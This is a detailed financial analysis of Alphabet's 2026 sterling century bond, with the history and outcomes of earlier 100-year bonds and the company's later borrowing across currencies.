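The British insurance regulator sets a 35% minimum for the fundamental spread, which leaves up to 65% for everything except defaults and downgrades. This gives a rough idea of how much these other risks might explain. The table applies different shares to the century bond, again assuming 40% recovery.

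| Share of the spread that pays for default | Chance of no default in 100 years, 76 basis points | 120 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 28% | 13% |
| Half | 53% | 37% |
| 35% | 64% | 50% |

The range from 13% to 64% is so wide that the spread is a poor guide to whether Alphabet will repay in 2126. Assuming the same risk every year makes the estimate even less reliable. Suppose investors think there is an even chance that Alphabet is very safe, with a 0.1% risk of default each year, or fragile, with a 3.9% risk. The average risk in the first year is 2%, the same as in the simple calculation for 120 basis points, but the chance of surviving a century is 46% instead of 13%, because Alphabet will very probably last if it is the safe kind.

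Buyers also had little reason to estimate the odds of a default in the distant future, because one that late would reduce the bond's present value only slightly. The next table assumes that Alphabet pays interest up to and including the year it defaults, and that holders then recover 40% of the principal. It discounts all payments at the bond's original yield.

| Default after | Value at the sale, per £100 of principal | Loss compared with the issue price |
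|---|---|---|
| 5 years | £55.4 | 44% |
| 20 years | £81.6 | 18% |
| 50 years | £96.7 | 3% |
| 75 years | £99.0 | 0.7% |

A buyer who knew that Alphabet would go bankrupt in 2076 should have paid only about £3 less for the bond. But that discount applies to someone who keeps the bond until the default. Most buyers will sell long before then, and they can lose money if other investors come to doubt that Alphabet will keep paying, even if it never misses a payment.

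## Who had sold 100-year bonds before, and how did their lenders fare?

American railways were selling 100-year bonds by the 1890s. The Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe issued 4% bonds in 1895, when it reorganised after a bankruptcy, and repaid them in 1995. *Study*, from the investment blog findvalue23 (2026), dates the issue to 1881, but a 100-year bond sold then would have matured in 1981. US prices rose roughly eighteenfold between 1895 and 1995, so the $1,000 repaid to a lender bought about as much as $55 had in 1895.

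Some governments have sold perpetual bonds, which pay interest but have no repayment date. Britain paid interest on its perpetual bonds, called consols, until it redeemed the last of them in 2015, but holders could still lose heavily. In 1975, with inflation above 20%, consols with a 2.5% coupon sold for less than £20 per £100 of face value. Yale University owns an even older perpetual bond, sold by a Dutch water board in 1648. Yale can still collect interest on it, but only €11.35 a year, partly because the board cut the rate from 5% to 2.5% during the eighteenth century.

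### The American wave of the 1990s

In July 1993 Disney sold $300 million of century bonds, and Coca-Cola sold its own a day later. The longest bonds at the time usually ran for 20 to 30 years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), but interest rates were very low by the standards of the day and companies wanted to lock them in. The table lists five of the decade's best-known century bonds, with spreads based on findvalue23's rounded figures for 30-year US government yields.

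| Borrower | Year | Amount | Coupon | Approximate spread, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | 1993 | $300 million | 7.55% | 95 |
| Coca-Cola | 1993 | $150 million | 7.375% | 85 |
| IBM | 1996 | $850 million | 7.125% | 40 |
| J.C. Penney | 1997 | $500 million | 7.625% | 100 |
| Motorola | 1997 | $300 million | 5.22% | Unclear |

Coca-Cola's bond yielded 7.455%, slightly less than Disney's, according to The Seattle Times' *Coca-Cola Follows Disney In Selling 100-Year Bonds* (1993), which also reported that Disney could repay early after 30 years and Coca-Cola could not. Lenders usually want a higher yield if the borrower can repay early, because the borrower will do so when rates have fallen and lenders must reinvest at those lower rates.

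That is roughly what happened to Disney's lenders. Under the terms given in a University of Washington teaching case, Disney could repay from July 2023 at 103.02% of principal, with the premium falling to zero by 2043. It repaid in 2023, according to findvalue23. Its original lenders had earned about 7.6% a year for 30 years, but they lost the other 70 years of interest. Coca-Cola's bond, with a slightly lower coupon, was trading at 123.5 in early 2026, about 20 points more than Disney had paid to repay its own. Alphabet's make-whole clause protects its lenders from this kind of loss.

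IBM's lenders have also done well, although IBM has not kept its old position in the industry. Its credit rating has fallen several times, including a cut from A+ to A over its purchase of the software company Red Hat, but it has kept paying interest. In early 2026 the bond was trading at 122.5% of face value, because its coupon of more than 7% was higher than the yield of a little under 6% that buyers wanted on similar debt.

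The price of IBM's 100-year bond fell 18% in a few months of 2013, when investors feared that the Federal Reserve would scale back its support for the bond market, according to *JCPenney's 100-Year Bond Gamble Falls Apart*, a Reuters article published by Business Insider. The price fell because yields rose across the market, and IBM was still rated AA- at the time.

Most of the bonds in this wave were much smaller than IBM's. *Century Bonds*, an academic study by Chan, Viswanath and Wong, examined 44 that companies sold between 1993 and 1998. More than half were for $200 million or less, and 30 had a rating of A or better. Disney and Coca-Cola each sold one of the three bonds from 1993, and the third was probably the Dutch bank ABN Amro's. The Bond Buyer mentions ABN Amro's bond in *100-year ports come to market; bond issue makes history. Maybe*, its report on the first 100-year municipal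 bond of the century, sold by the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey.

### J.C. Penney's bankruptcy

J.C. Penney was the only retailer among the century-bond borrowers of 1997. It had an A rating from S&P, had just reported record holiday sales and had recently bought the Eckerd drugstore chain for $3.3 billion. By late 2013 its rating was CCC-, far below investment grade, and its bond had fallen to 67 cents on the dollar. Default insurance prices implied a 65% chance of default within five years and an 85% chance within ten.

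Some investors hoped that the value of Penney's buildings would protect them. But Bonnie Baha, a portfolio manager at the investment firm DoubleLine, told Reuters that she didn't think much of the big stores' property in the age of Amazon. DoubleLine had refused to buy Penney's bonds for years. Their price later fell to 22.5 cents on the dollar, according to Wolf Street's *I'm in Awe of How Long Zombies Like J.C. Penney Keep Getting*. Penney filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, after the pandemic closed its stores. Fortune (2020) counted it as the third prominent retail bankruptcy in two weeks.

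The value of the buildings went to other lenders. In November 2020 a court approved a plan that put 160 properties and the company's own distribution centres into new companies. JCPenney (2020) announced that these would belong to the lenders with first claim on its assets and those who had financed it during the bankruptcy. Holders of the century bond had no such claim. The plan set aside $750,000 for $1.35 billion of claims from unsecured noteholders, less than six cents for every $100 owed, and their trustees could deduct expenses from that first. Noteholders could also share up to $15 million of later payments with other creditors. Receiving all of it would have added $1.11 per $100 owed.

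This recovery was far below the 40% usually assumed. How much century bondholders recover depends heavily on what the company pledges to other lenders after selling the bond, and Alphabet's bond contract doesn't limit secured borrowing either.

The original lenders still received more cash than they lent. Someone who paid $100 in 1997 and held the bond until Penney defaulted collected about $175 in interest, a return of roughly 5.3% a year even if they recovered none of the principal. That was a poor reward for the risk, because the US government was paying about 6.6% on 30-year bonds when Penney borrowed.

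Later buyers did worse because they received fewer years of interest. Someone who bought at 67 cents in late 2013 collected only about 50 cents before the bankruptcy and lost about a quarter of their money.

### Motorola's break-up

Motorola, which issued the last famous technology century bond before Alphabet's, survived but became a very different company from the one its lenders had known. It was one of America's 25 largest companies in 1997 but ranked about 232nd by 2026, according to Finshots' *Would you put your money in a 100-year bond?*. It spun off its mobile phone business as Motorola Mobility, which Google bought in 2012 and later sold to the Chinese company Lenovo, according to EncycloReader. Google, now part of Alphabet, therefore briefly owned the best-known part of Motorola's business, but it didn't take on the century bond debt.

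Motorola Solutions, which sells radios and other communications equipment, still owes the money. Motorola bought back $138.2 million of principal from holders who accepted its offer (Motorola, 2010), and TradingView's *Motorola, Inc. 5.22% 01-OCT-2097* lists only $113.8 million as still outstanding. Lenders who kept the bond through the break-up have continued to receive interest.

The 5.22% coupon has puzzled some writers because the US government was paying more on 30-year debt. Findvalue23 asks whether investors really thought Motorola safer than the Treasury. Motorola probably sold the bond far below par, which would have lifted the yield above the coupon. *Debt and Credit Facilities* shows that Motorola valued the debt at $93 million in its accounts at the end of 2025, 82% of the principal still owed. Companies that sell a bond at a discount record it at the lower value and raise that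 value slowly towards par. If buyers paid 75% of par in 1997, for example, they earned a yield of about 7%, in line with what other companies were paying.

Motorola therefore borrowed at a higher rate than Finshots suggests when it compares the 5.22% coupon with current yields of about 6%. A company that receives $75 for each $100 of face value and pays $5.22 a year is paying about 7%. The bond's price of 82.4 in early 2026 also does not show that the first lenders lost money, since they had probably paid less than that.

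### The tax dispute

In the 1990s the US Treasury argued that some very long bonds were effectively shares, and tried to end the tax deduction for their interest because companies cannot deduct dividends. The Treasury announced the plan on 7 December 1995 as part of the president's balanced-budget proposal, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 857* (1995). It would have stopped companies from deducting interest on debt with an average maturity of more than 40 years.

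IBM's century bond, sold a year later, cost it $60.6 million in annual interest. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, deducting that interest was worth about $21 million a year.

One argument for treating such a bond as equity is that its principal is worth almost nothing today. At a yield of 7.3%, $100 repaid in a century is worth about nine cents now. The lender is paying almost entirely for the interest, much like a buyer of preferred stock, a type of share that pays a fixed dividend. In its *General Explanations FY1998*, the U.S. Treasury complained that companies were exploiting unclear rules to deduct interest on instruments with "substantial equity features". It added that many of these companies had issued the new debt in exchange for preferred stock.

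But a company that skips an interest payment is in default, unlike one that skips a dividend. Century bondholders also rank ahead of shareholders and are paid no more if profits rise. The yields on century bonds suggest that investors saw them as debt. The average coupon in Chan and colleagues' sample was 7.30%, about 0.65 percentage points above the average 30-year government yield in 1996 and 1997. Shares have historically returned about seven percentage points more than that government yield.

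Under the Treasury's draft, tax officials would have ignored any right to repay a bond early when measuring its length, so an option to repay after 30 years, like Disney's, would not have helped a similar bond keep its deduction. According to the Senate Finance Committee print, the rule would generally have applied only to bonds issued on or after the date when a congressional committee first acted on it. Companies considering a century bond therefore had a reason to sell it soon.

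Companies and banks opposed the plan. *Pearl Harbor Proposal Targets Debt Securities*, a commentary by the law firm Wood LLP, reported an outcry from companies that had deals for long-term bonds under way. Congress didn't adopt the proposal in 1996, or when the Treasury tried again the following year. Alphabet can deduct the interest on its bond partly because the proposal failed both times.

Of the 44 bonds in the academic study, 38 date from 1996 to 1998, after the Treasury first threatened to end the tax deduction for interest on such bonds. The threat may have hurried some borrowers, as findvalue23 argues, but yields were falling at the same time and would have attracted them anyway. The contracts are more direct evidence that companies cared about the deduction. Chan and colleagues found the terms of 39 bonds, and 32 of them let the company repay the bond early or shorten its life if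 it lost the deduction. Alphabet's tax clause covers a different event, a change in the law that would force it to pay its lenders extra.

Shorter bonds earn the tax deduction too, so a company's wish to keep it doesn't show that it borrowed for 100 years to get it. Chan and colleagues compared 34 of the borrowers with other companies in their industries. The 34 were much larger and relied more on long-term debt, but their tax bills weren't significantly higher relative to their assets. The researchers conclude that tax was not the main motive.

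### Does a century bond behave like a share?

The same study tried to settle whether century bonds are closer to debt or equity by measuring risk. It used beta, which describes how far an investment tends to move when the stock market does. A share with a beta of 1 usually moves in line with the market. The risk of a company's assets falls on its shareholders and lenders together, so:

equity beta = asset beta + (D/E) × (asset beta − debt beta)

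D is the value of the debt and E is the value of the shares. Ordinary lenders bear little market risk, so their beta is low, and borrowing more from them makes the shares riskier. If century bondholders bore as much risk as shareholders, selling more of those bonds would not make the shares riskier. Chan and colleagues separated century bonds from other debt and estimated the effect of each on the share betas of 39 companies. Ordinary debt raised beta, as expected, with a coefficient of 0.086. The coefficient for century bonds was −9.29, and the researchers took the negative sign to mean that the bonds were closer to equity.

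The number is too large to support that conclusion. In the formula, it should equal the asset beta minus the beta of the century bonds. If the assets had a beta of about 0.94, the constant in the study's equation, the bonds' beta would be about 10. A 1% fall in the stock market would then tend to cut their price by about 10%, far more than almost any share would lose. Century bonds made up only 1.3% of the companies' total value on average, so the estimate could easily have picked up some other difference between the companies. Railways and utilities, for instance, may have had steadier shares and sold larger century bonds relative to their size.

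Shareholders reacted little. Around the 13 announcements that the researchers could date, share prices rose by an average of 0.35% relative to the market over three days, a gain so small that it could easily be chance. The study did not measure what lenders earned.

### Was Alphabet really the first since the dot-com era?

Bloomberg Law broke the news of Alphabet's plans and, in its headline, called the bond the technology industry's first 100-year bond since the dot-com era. Sharecast News (2026) attributes the claim to data compiled by Bloomberg. The earlier bond was Motorola's.

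Motorola sold that bond in October 1997, almost two and a half years before technology shares peaked in March 2000. The dot-com boom had begun by 1997, so the phrase is defensible, but it suggests that technology companies were borrowing for 100 years at the height of the bubble. Chan and colleagues looked for century bonds from 1999 and 2000 and found none.

Finshots names one possible exception, Rockwell, which sold a century bond in 1998. It calls Rockwell a software company, but at the time Rockwell mainly made factory automation equipment and aircraft electronics. Whether that counts as technology is debatable, and Motorola also made chips, pagers and radios as well as phones. Counting Rockwell would move the date by only a year.

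There is no obvious case of a technology company selling a 100-year bond between the late 1990s and Alphabet's sale in 2026. GMO (2017), an American asset manager that has bought century bonds, lists borrowers from this period such as universities, hospitals, a water utility and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, but no technology company. Describing Alphabet's bond as "the first by a technology company since the late 1990s" is accurate whether or not Rockwell counts as a technology company.

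### The sterling bonds

Earlier sellers of 100-year sterling bonds include the French energy company EDF, the University of Oxford, the medical research charity Wellcome Trust, and Mexico, which sold £1 billion of them in 2014 with a coupon of 5.625%. British newspapers named the first three, which O'Donnell (2026), in *Google to join exclusive club giving long-term backing to UK economy*, and Lyon both described as the only ones.

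EDF borrowed £1.35 billion in the same year at 6%, close to Alphabet's rate. The French state has since taken full ownership of the company, which has kept paying. The bond's high coupon also limits how far its price falls when yields rise. If buyers wanted a 7% yield today, the bond would still be worth about £86 per £100 of principal.

Oxford and the Wellcome Trust borrowed when rates were far lower. Oxford sold £750 million of bonds with a 2.544% coupon in December 2017, and Wellcome sold the same amount a few weeks later at 2.517%. GlobalCapital's *Balls of steel, or crystal?* asked at the time how anyone could confidently model growth and inflation for a century, and pointed out that interest rates had often been well above 2.5%.

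Interest rates rose within five years. Wellcome has the highest possible credit rating, so its bond should yield more than the longest gilt but less than Alphabet's century bond. On the day of Alphabet's sale, Wellcome's bond would have been worth about £52 per £100 of principal at the gilt's yield and about £41 at Alphabet's. By that estimate, the original lenders had lost roughly half their money or more before counting interest, even though the charity's credit had not weakened. Oxford's bond has almost the same coupon and maturity, so its lenders should have fared much the same.

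Oxford had been teaching for about 900 years when it borrowed, and many reports on Alphabet's bond contrasted the university's age with Google's. Oxford's age may be some indication of whether it will repay in 2117, but it didn't help lenders who needed to sell in 2026.

### Austria and Argentina

Austria's lenders have lost even more. The country's 2.1% bond due in 2117 was trading at 58.60 in February 2026, down from about par in 2017. In 2019 Austria sold more of the same bond at a yield of about 1.2%, according to AIER, which meant a price of about €152 per €100 of principal. By February 2026, those buyers had lost more than 60% of what they paid, or about half after counting interest.

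Austria issued a second century bond in 2020 with a coupon of 0.85%. Findvalue23 put its price at 30.9 in early 2026, which means it had lost about two-thirds of its value in under six years. Austria has not missed a payment on either bond.

Argentina's century bond looked much riskier and proved to be so. The government sold $2.75 billion of it in June 2017, only a year after settling a long dispute with creditors over its previous default. The coupon was 7.125%, and the bond sold at 90% of face value to yield about 7.9%. Argentina defaulted in May 2020 and exchanged its old bonds that summer for new ones that paid much less interest. Analysts valued the new bonds at around 55 cents per dollar of old principal.

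By then, an original lender had collected five interest payments totaling about $17.80 per $100 of principal. Including the value of the new bonds, the lender had about $73 for an investment of $90, a loss of roughly a fifth. Buyers of Austria's 0.85% bond had lost a much larger share of their investment by 2026, even though Austria, unlike Argentina, didn't default.

The comparison is a little unfair to Austria. Its lenders still own a claim on a reliable government, and the price will recover if yields fall, while Argentina's lenders had to give up part of their claim permanently. But for an investor who has to sell, a loss caused by interest rates is as real as one caused by a default. The difference between the two countries' bonds comes largely from the coupon, because Argentina's lenders received a high income from the start and had paid a price that reflected the risk of default.

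Mexico has been the steadiest issuer of century bonds among the riskier governments. Fortune (2011) reported that it sold $1 billion of them in late 2010. Its sterling bond and one in euros followed. China and the Philippines had sold century bonds before Mexico. When Mexico's deal appeared, the fund manager Riddell noted in *An emerging market country issues lots of century bonds* that the Philippines had sold its bond in June 1997, a month before the Asian financial crisis began.

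### Low yields and market peaks

The table puts the main bonds together. Prices are from early 2026, per 100 of principal.

| Issuer | Year | Coupon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | 1993 | 7.55% | Repaid early in 2023, at about 103 |
| Coca-Cola | 1993 | 7.375% | Still paying; price 123.5 |
| IBM | 1996 | 7.125% | Still paying; price 122.5 |
| J.C. Penney | 1997 | 7.625% | Bankrupt in 2020; almost no recovery |
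| Motorola | 1997 | 5.22% | Company split up; still paying; price 82.4 |
| Norfolk Southern | 1997 | 7.9% | Still paying; price 130.8 |
| Mexico (dollars) | 2010 | 5.75% | Still paying |
| EDF | 2014 | 6% | Still paying |
| Petrobras | 2015 | 6.85% | Still paying; price 95 |
| Argentina | 2017 | 7.125% | Defaulted in 2020 |
| Austria | 2017 | 2.1% | Still paying; price 58.6 |
| University of Oxford | 2017 | 2.544% | Still paying; price probably 40 to 55 |
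| Wellcome Trust | 2018 | 2.517% | Still paying; price probably 40 to 55 |
| Austria | 2020 | 0.85% | Still paying; price 30.9 |
| Norfolk Southern | 2021 | 4.1% | Still paying; price 68.7 |

Among the borrowers that kept paying, the differences in bond prices come mostly from the coupons. The 1997 bond of Norfolk Southern, an American railway, was worth almost twice as much as its 2021 bond. The same company owes both, so the gap has little to do with credit risk.

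Two of these 15 bonds defaulted, but they can't be used to estimate a default rate because they are the ones that journalists and investors remember. Reuters, using data from the research service IFR, counted 65 American century bonds worth $16.29 billion sold between Disney's sale and late 2013, and nobody seems to have published what became of them all. The number sold is also uncertain. Finshots counts 41 for 1997 alone, while Chan and colleagues found 23, partly because they included only one bond per company per year.

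Borrowers tend to sell century bonds when yields are low compared with the recent past, which lets them fix a lower interest cost for 100 years. Disney and Coca-Cola sold theirs in 1993. The academic sample has none from 1994, when yields jumped, and the number peaked in 1997, after yields had come down again. Euromoney's *US long bonds* attributed a revival in 2010, when Norfolk Southern and the Dutch bank Rabobank both sold century bonds, to low yields. In 2016 Ireland and Belgium borrowed for 100 years at about 2.3%.

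It is much harder to show that borrowers sell century bonds when yields are at their lowest. Yields kept falling for years after the sales of the 1990s, which is why those bonds now trade above par and why Disney wanted to repay. In 2011 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold $750 million of century bonds at 5.6%. A Barclays banker quoted in Euromoney's *Century-bond flurry signals US market has peaked* saw signs that a bull market dating from the early 1990s was ending. Two years later, MIT's bond yielded about 3.9%, which implies a price of more than 140% of face value. After losing 19% in the sell-off of 2013, it was still worth about 115%. Only the borrowers of roughly 2016 to 2021 locked in their rates shortly before a large and lasting rise.

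Century bonds have an equally mixed record as a warning of trouble in credit or stock markets. GlobalCapital cites Rabobank, which sold its century bond in 2010 with a triple-A rating and lost that rating at S&P in November 2011. The Philippines sold its bond in 1997, even closer to a crisis. But American companies had stopped selling century bonds before the stock market peaked in 2000, and the busiest year, 1997, was three years before the peak, too early to be a useful signal. Crises are fairly common, so it is easy to find one that followed a century bond within a few years.

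The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of bonds. Companies that borrow in the same year face the same interest rates and investor mood, so 23 bonds from 1997 are closer to one observation than to 23. Since 1993 there have been perhaps three episodes of century-bond sales: the mid-1990s, 2010 to 2015, and the period of very low European rates that ended in 2022. Alphabet's bond doesn't fit the pattern especially well, because its coupon is among the higher ones on century bonds sold since the 1990s.

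## What has happened to the bond and to Alphabet's borrowing since February?

The century bond lost almost a tenth of its price in its first five months. Buyers paid 99.732 in February. On 23 July 2026 the bid price (what dealers will pay for the bond) was 89.978, the first time it had fallen below 90, according to *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔*, from the Chinese technology news site TMTPost.

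By then an original buyer had earned about £2.70 of interest per £100 of principal, which reduced the overall loss to about 7%. A bondholder who sells between two interest dates still receives the interest earned so far, because the new buyer pays it on top of the quoted price. Lyon put the loss at more than 7% on the same morning, a figure that may include interest or may be based on an older price. If the price stayed at 89.978, someone who bought in February would break even in September 2027.

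The fall in price doesn't change what Alphabet pays, but it shows what the company gained by selling in February. At a price of 89.978, the bond yields about 6.80% a year, up from 6.14% at the sale. To sell the same bond at par in July, Alphabet would have needed a coupon of about 6.8%, which would have cost nearly £7 million more a year for a century.

The press does not seem to have reported a newer price. Gilt yields fell after the October Budget, so the bond may have recovered some of its loss. The table shows roughly what the bond would be worth at different yields on the gilt due in 2073, which the banks used to price it.

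| Yield on the 2073 gilt | Spread of 100 basis points | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75% | £105.0 | £101.4 | £98.1 |
| 5.25% | £96.5 | £93.5 | £90.6 |
| 5.75% | £89.2 | £86.6 | £84.2 |

### Gilts did most of the damage

The United States first struck Iran in late February, a couple of weeks after Alphabet's sale. Investors began to expect higher long-run inflation, and bond yields rose across the developed world. Lyon reported that long-term British debt came under particular stress because the country imports much of its energy and has high electricity costs.

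On 5 May the 30-year gilt yield reached 5.798%, its highest since 1998, up from about 5.35% when Alphabet sold its bond. Alliance News' *UK long-term borrowing costs increase to 28-year high* (2026) attributed the high to inflation and to political uncertainty before that week's local elections. Yields hit a 28-year high again later in the month, when members of the prime minister's party called on him to quit and the deadlock between the United States and Iran pushed up the oil price, according to Morningstar's *UK borrowing costs hit 28-year high on UK PM leadership uncertainty*.

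Alphabet's spread also widened from 120 basis points at the sale, and TMTPost reported that it had reached 139.8 at one point. These figures and the bond's price are enough to estimate how much of the loss came from the wider spread. The yields in the table are on the twice-yearly basis that the gilt market uses.

| | 10 February | 23 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 99.732 | 89.978 | −9.754 |
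| Century bond's yield | 6.05% | 6.69% | +0.64 points |
| Spread | 1.20 points | 1.40 points | +0.20 points |
| Gilt yield (yield minus spread) | 4.85% | 5.29% | +0.44 points |

Higher gilt yields account for about £6.75 of the £9.75 fall, and the wider spread accounts for about £3. The spread's share could be smaller, because 139.8 was a high and the spread may have been lower on 23 July.

All of this assumes that the 139.8 figure is measured against the same gilt as the 120. TMTPost doesn't name its "risk-free" benchmark, and the choice matters because the spread at the sale was 120 basis points over the 2073 gilt but only 70 to 76 over a 30-year one. The 2073 gilt is much more likely. If TMTPost had used a 30-year gilt, that gilt would have been yielding 5.29% in July, about the same as in February, and the wider spread would explain the entire loss. But TMTPost attributes the fall partly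 to rising government bond yields, and the 30-year gilt yielded half a percentage point more than that in May.

The price in May supports the idea that spreads contributed something. The century bond was still above £90, even though gilt yields were already at a 28-year high. If the spread had stayed at 120 basis points, a 0.45-percentage-point rise in gilt yields would have lowered the price only to about £93.

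Alphabet itself helped to widen the spread. In July it raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to as much as $205 billion and reported negative free cash flow. The larger spending plan helped to trigger a sell-off in technology companies' bonds, according to *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026). Around the same time, the spread on a SpaceX bond widened, and investors were lukewarm about a deal to finance a data centre for Meta.

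Lana Vaselova of Cbonds, a bond data company, also thought the price reflected doubts about AI. Colliander (2026), in *Alphabets 100-årsobligation har problem redan efter fem månader*, repeats her comment to City AM that almost all technology companies' debt had lost value during the year. That is weak evidence on its own, because higher government yields would also have lowered prices. The spread is a better measure, and it had moved by a fifth of a percentage point.

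Vaselova also said the bond was extremely sensitive to interest rates, and that this had attracted buyers when rates looked likely to fall. The 2073 gilt, the British government's longest conventional bond, is even more sensitive. If its yield rose from 4.85% to 5.29%, its price fell from about £31 to just under £28, a loss of 10%. Investors who bought the gilt in February had therefore lost about as much by July as buyers of Alphabet's bond, and had earned less interest.

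### Would another point cost 15 pence?

TMTPost added that each further rise of one percentage point in the yield could cut the price by nearly 15 pence per pound of principal. That figure looks like a percentage mistaken for a sum of money. At July's yield, the bond's duration implies a fall of about 14.7%, or a little over 13 pence on a price of 90 pence.

Even 13 pence is too high an estimate for a one-point rise in yield, because convexity means the price falls more slowly as the yield rises. Recalculating the price at a yield of 7.80% gives about 78.4 pence, a drop of 11.5 pence. A one-point fall in yield would add about 15.5 pence.

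The percentage is also smaller than it was in February, when the duration was 16.2. At a higher yield, the distant payments make up less of the price, so the bond becomes a little less sensitive to changes in yield as its price falls.

### Six more currencies

Alphabet kept borrowing after February, but not in sterling. In early May it sold €9 billion of bonds and its first Canadian dollar bonds, worth C$8.5 billion. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) lists six euro tranches, with coupons from 3.2% on the notes due in 2030 to 4.8% on the longest-dated notes.

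Alphabet sold yen bonds later the same month. By late October, it had raised the equivalent of $35.8 billion outside the dollar market, and subtracting its other non-dollar sales leaves roughly $4 billion for the yen bonds.

In June Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares, including $10 billion worth to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. That was considerably more than the just over $50 billion of debt it sold in the first half of the year, according to Yicai's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026).

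That was good for bondholders, who rank ahead of shareholders. It was also a sharp reversal for Alphabet, which had spent $45.7 billion on buybacks in 2025.

### Paying more for dollars in August

On 6 August Alphabet sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in ten tranches, with maturities from two to 40 years. Dina reported that orders peaked at about $115 billion, which only deals by Oracle and Amazon had exceeded in 2026.

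Alphabet's February dollar notes shared seven maturities with its August notes, so the coupons can be compared directly. The August figures come from *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*, published by Davis Polk, the banks' law firm.

| Year due | Coupon in February | Coupon in August | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3.700% | 4.625% | 0.925 |
| 2031 | 4.100% | 4.875% | 0.775 |
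| 2033 | 4.400% | 5.200% | 0.800 |
| 2036 | 4.800% | 5.450% | 0.650 |
| 2046 | 5.500% | 6.250% | 0.750 |
| 2056 | 5.650% | 6.375% | 0.725 |
| 2066 | 5.750% | 6.500% | 0.750 |

At February's rates, Alphabet would have paid about $169 million a year less on these seven tranches. The 40-year dollar bond now has a higher coupon than the 100-year sterling one.

Lenders to Alphabet wanted a wider margin, and US government yields had also risen. The spread on the 40-year bond rose from 95 basis points in February to 130 in August, which explains a little under half of the increase in its coupon. A wider spread explains less than a third of the rise in the century bond's yield.

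Part of the difference is probably a new-issue concession, the extra yield a borrower often has to offer over its existing bonds when it sells a lot of debt at once. The banks first offered the 40-year bond at a spread of 155 basis points, then tightened it to 130. Yicai reported that the spreads on offer were up to 40 basis points above those on Alphabet's existing bonds. If the gap on the 40-year bond was 40 points at the opening, the existing bonds were trading at about 115 and the final concession was about 15. The spread on Alphabet's long dollar debt would then have widened by about 20 basis points since February, the same as on the century bond.

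The banks also told investors that Alphabet planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. Yicai interpreted the message as an attempt to calm fears that technology companies would issue too much debt. Investors who expect a borrower to sell more bonds at any moment have reason to wait or ask for a higher yield, because each new sale can push down the price of the bonds they already own. Alphabet made its two US sales for 2026 in February and August, and borrowed in other markets for the rest of the year.

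### Australia, Europe and Asia

Alphabet next borrowed in Australia, where it raised A$5.5 billion. Some of that debt pays a floating rate, which resets as market rates change and started at 5.396%, according to *Alphabet emittiert variabel verzinste Anleihe in Australischen Dollar mit aktuell 5,396% Kupon* (2026). Rising rates are much less of a risk for holders of floating-rate bonds than for holders of the century bond, because the interest on floating-rate bonds rises too.

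On Monday 2 November, Alphabet launched a €6 billion bond sale in seven tranches. Orders passed €17 billion, according to *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026). The headline mistakenly gives the amount in dollars.

Ten days later, Alphabet sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026) lists yields of 4.35% to 5.20% on the Hong Kong tranches, which last up to ten years, and 2.50% to 3.80% on the Singapore tranches, which last up to 30. Reuters reported that strong demand let Alphabet increase the amount. With these sales, the company had issued bonds in nine currencies since the start of 2025.

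The table compares the main sales and adds Amazon's first sterling bonds, which it sold in September. Law firms' announcements don't include spreads or orders, so some cells are empty.

| Sale in 2026 | Amount | Longest bond | Spread on longest bond, basis points | Orders | Orders per unit sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, dollars, February | $20 billion | 40 years | 95 | Over $100 billion | 5.0 |
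| Alphabet, sterling, February | £5.5 billion | 100 years | 120 | About £30 billion | 5.5 |
| Alphabet, euros, May | €9 billion | Due after 2045 | – | – | – |
| Alphabet, dollars, August | $25 billion | 40 years | 130 | About $115 billion | 4.6 |
| Amazon, sterling, September | £4.25 billion | 19 years | – | £10.65 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet, euros, November | €6 billion | – | – | Over €17 billion | 2.8 |

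Orders fell relative to the amounts on sale over the year. Some of the decline may come from counting orders at different times, and the euro and dollar markets have different investors. But Alphabet had to offer a higher yield in August than in February and still drew fewer orders per dollar of debt on sale, which suggests that demand had weakened a little.

### Has anyone sold another century bond?

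Amazon's sale is the closest comparison with Alphabet's February deal. It raised £1.25 billion less, so Alphabet kept its sterling record. Investors ordered two and a half times the amount on sale, compared with five and a half times for Alphabet.

Amazon also sold no sterling bond longer than 19 years. Four of Alphabet's five sterling tranches drew orders for about four and a half times their size, so the century bond explains only part of the gap in demand between the two companies. The sterling market had changed by September: gilt yields had twice hit 28-year highs, bonds from several hyperscalers had sold off, and sterling funds already owned a good deal of Alphabet's debt. Amazon's choice of maturities may also have reduced demand, because insurers looking for a 30-year bond had nothing to bid for.

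No other hyperscaler appears to have sold a century bond since Alphabet did. In July, TMTPost described Alphabet's as having the longest remaining maturity of any benchmark-size senior corporate bond in the world. A comparable 100-year bond sold after February would have had longer to run, so none can have been sold by then. The longest maturity in the big sales reported since was 40 years.

Nuwan Goonetilleke of Phoenix had expected other hyperscalers to copy the sale. They haven't, and the rise in yields is a likely reason, since borrowers tend to issue century bonds when rates look low. A company that expects yields to fall can borrow for ten or 20 years and refinance later.

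### Spending more cash than comes in

In February, Alphabet planned capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. By October it had raised the range to $195 billion to $205 billion, and Gerut reported that the company expected spending to reach $300 billion in 2027.

The third-quarter results in the table come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and the second-quarter figure comes from Gerut. The first-quarter cash flow is the nine-month total minus the other two quarters.

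| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | +$10.1 billion |
| Second quarter | $39.0 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third quarter | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Nine months | $127.1 billion | $132.0 billion | −$4.8 billion |

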